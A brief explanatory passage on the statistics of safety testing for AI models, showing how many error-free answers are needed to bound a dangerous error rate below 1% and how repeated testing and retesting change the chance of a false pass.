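To show with 95% confidence that a model meets such a limit, for example a dangerous error rate below 1%, a company needs about 300 answers with no dangerous errors. Repeated attempts weaken the check. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing, so if a company tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the company retests each passing model on 300 new prompts, the chance that at least one passes both tests is about 5%.
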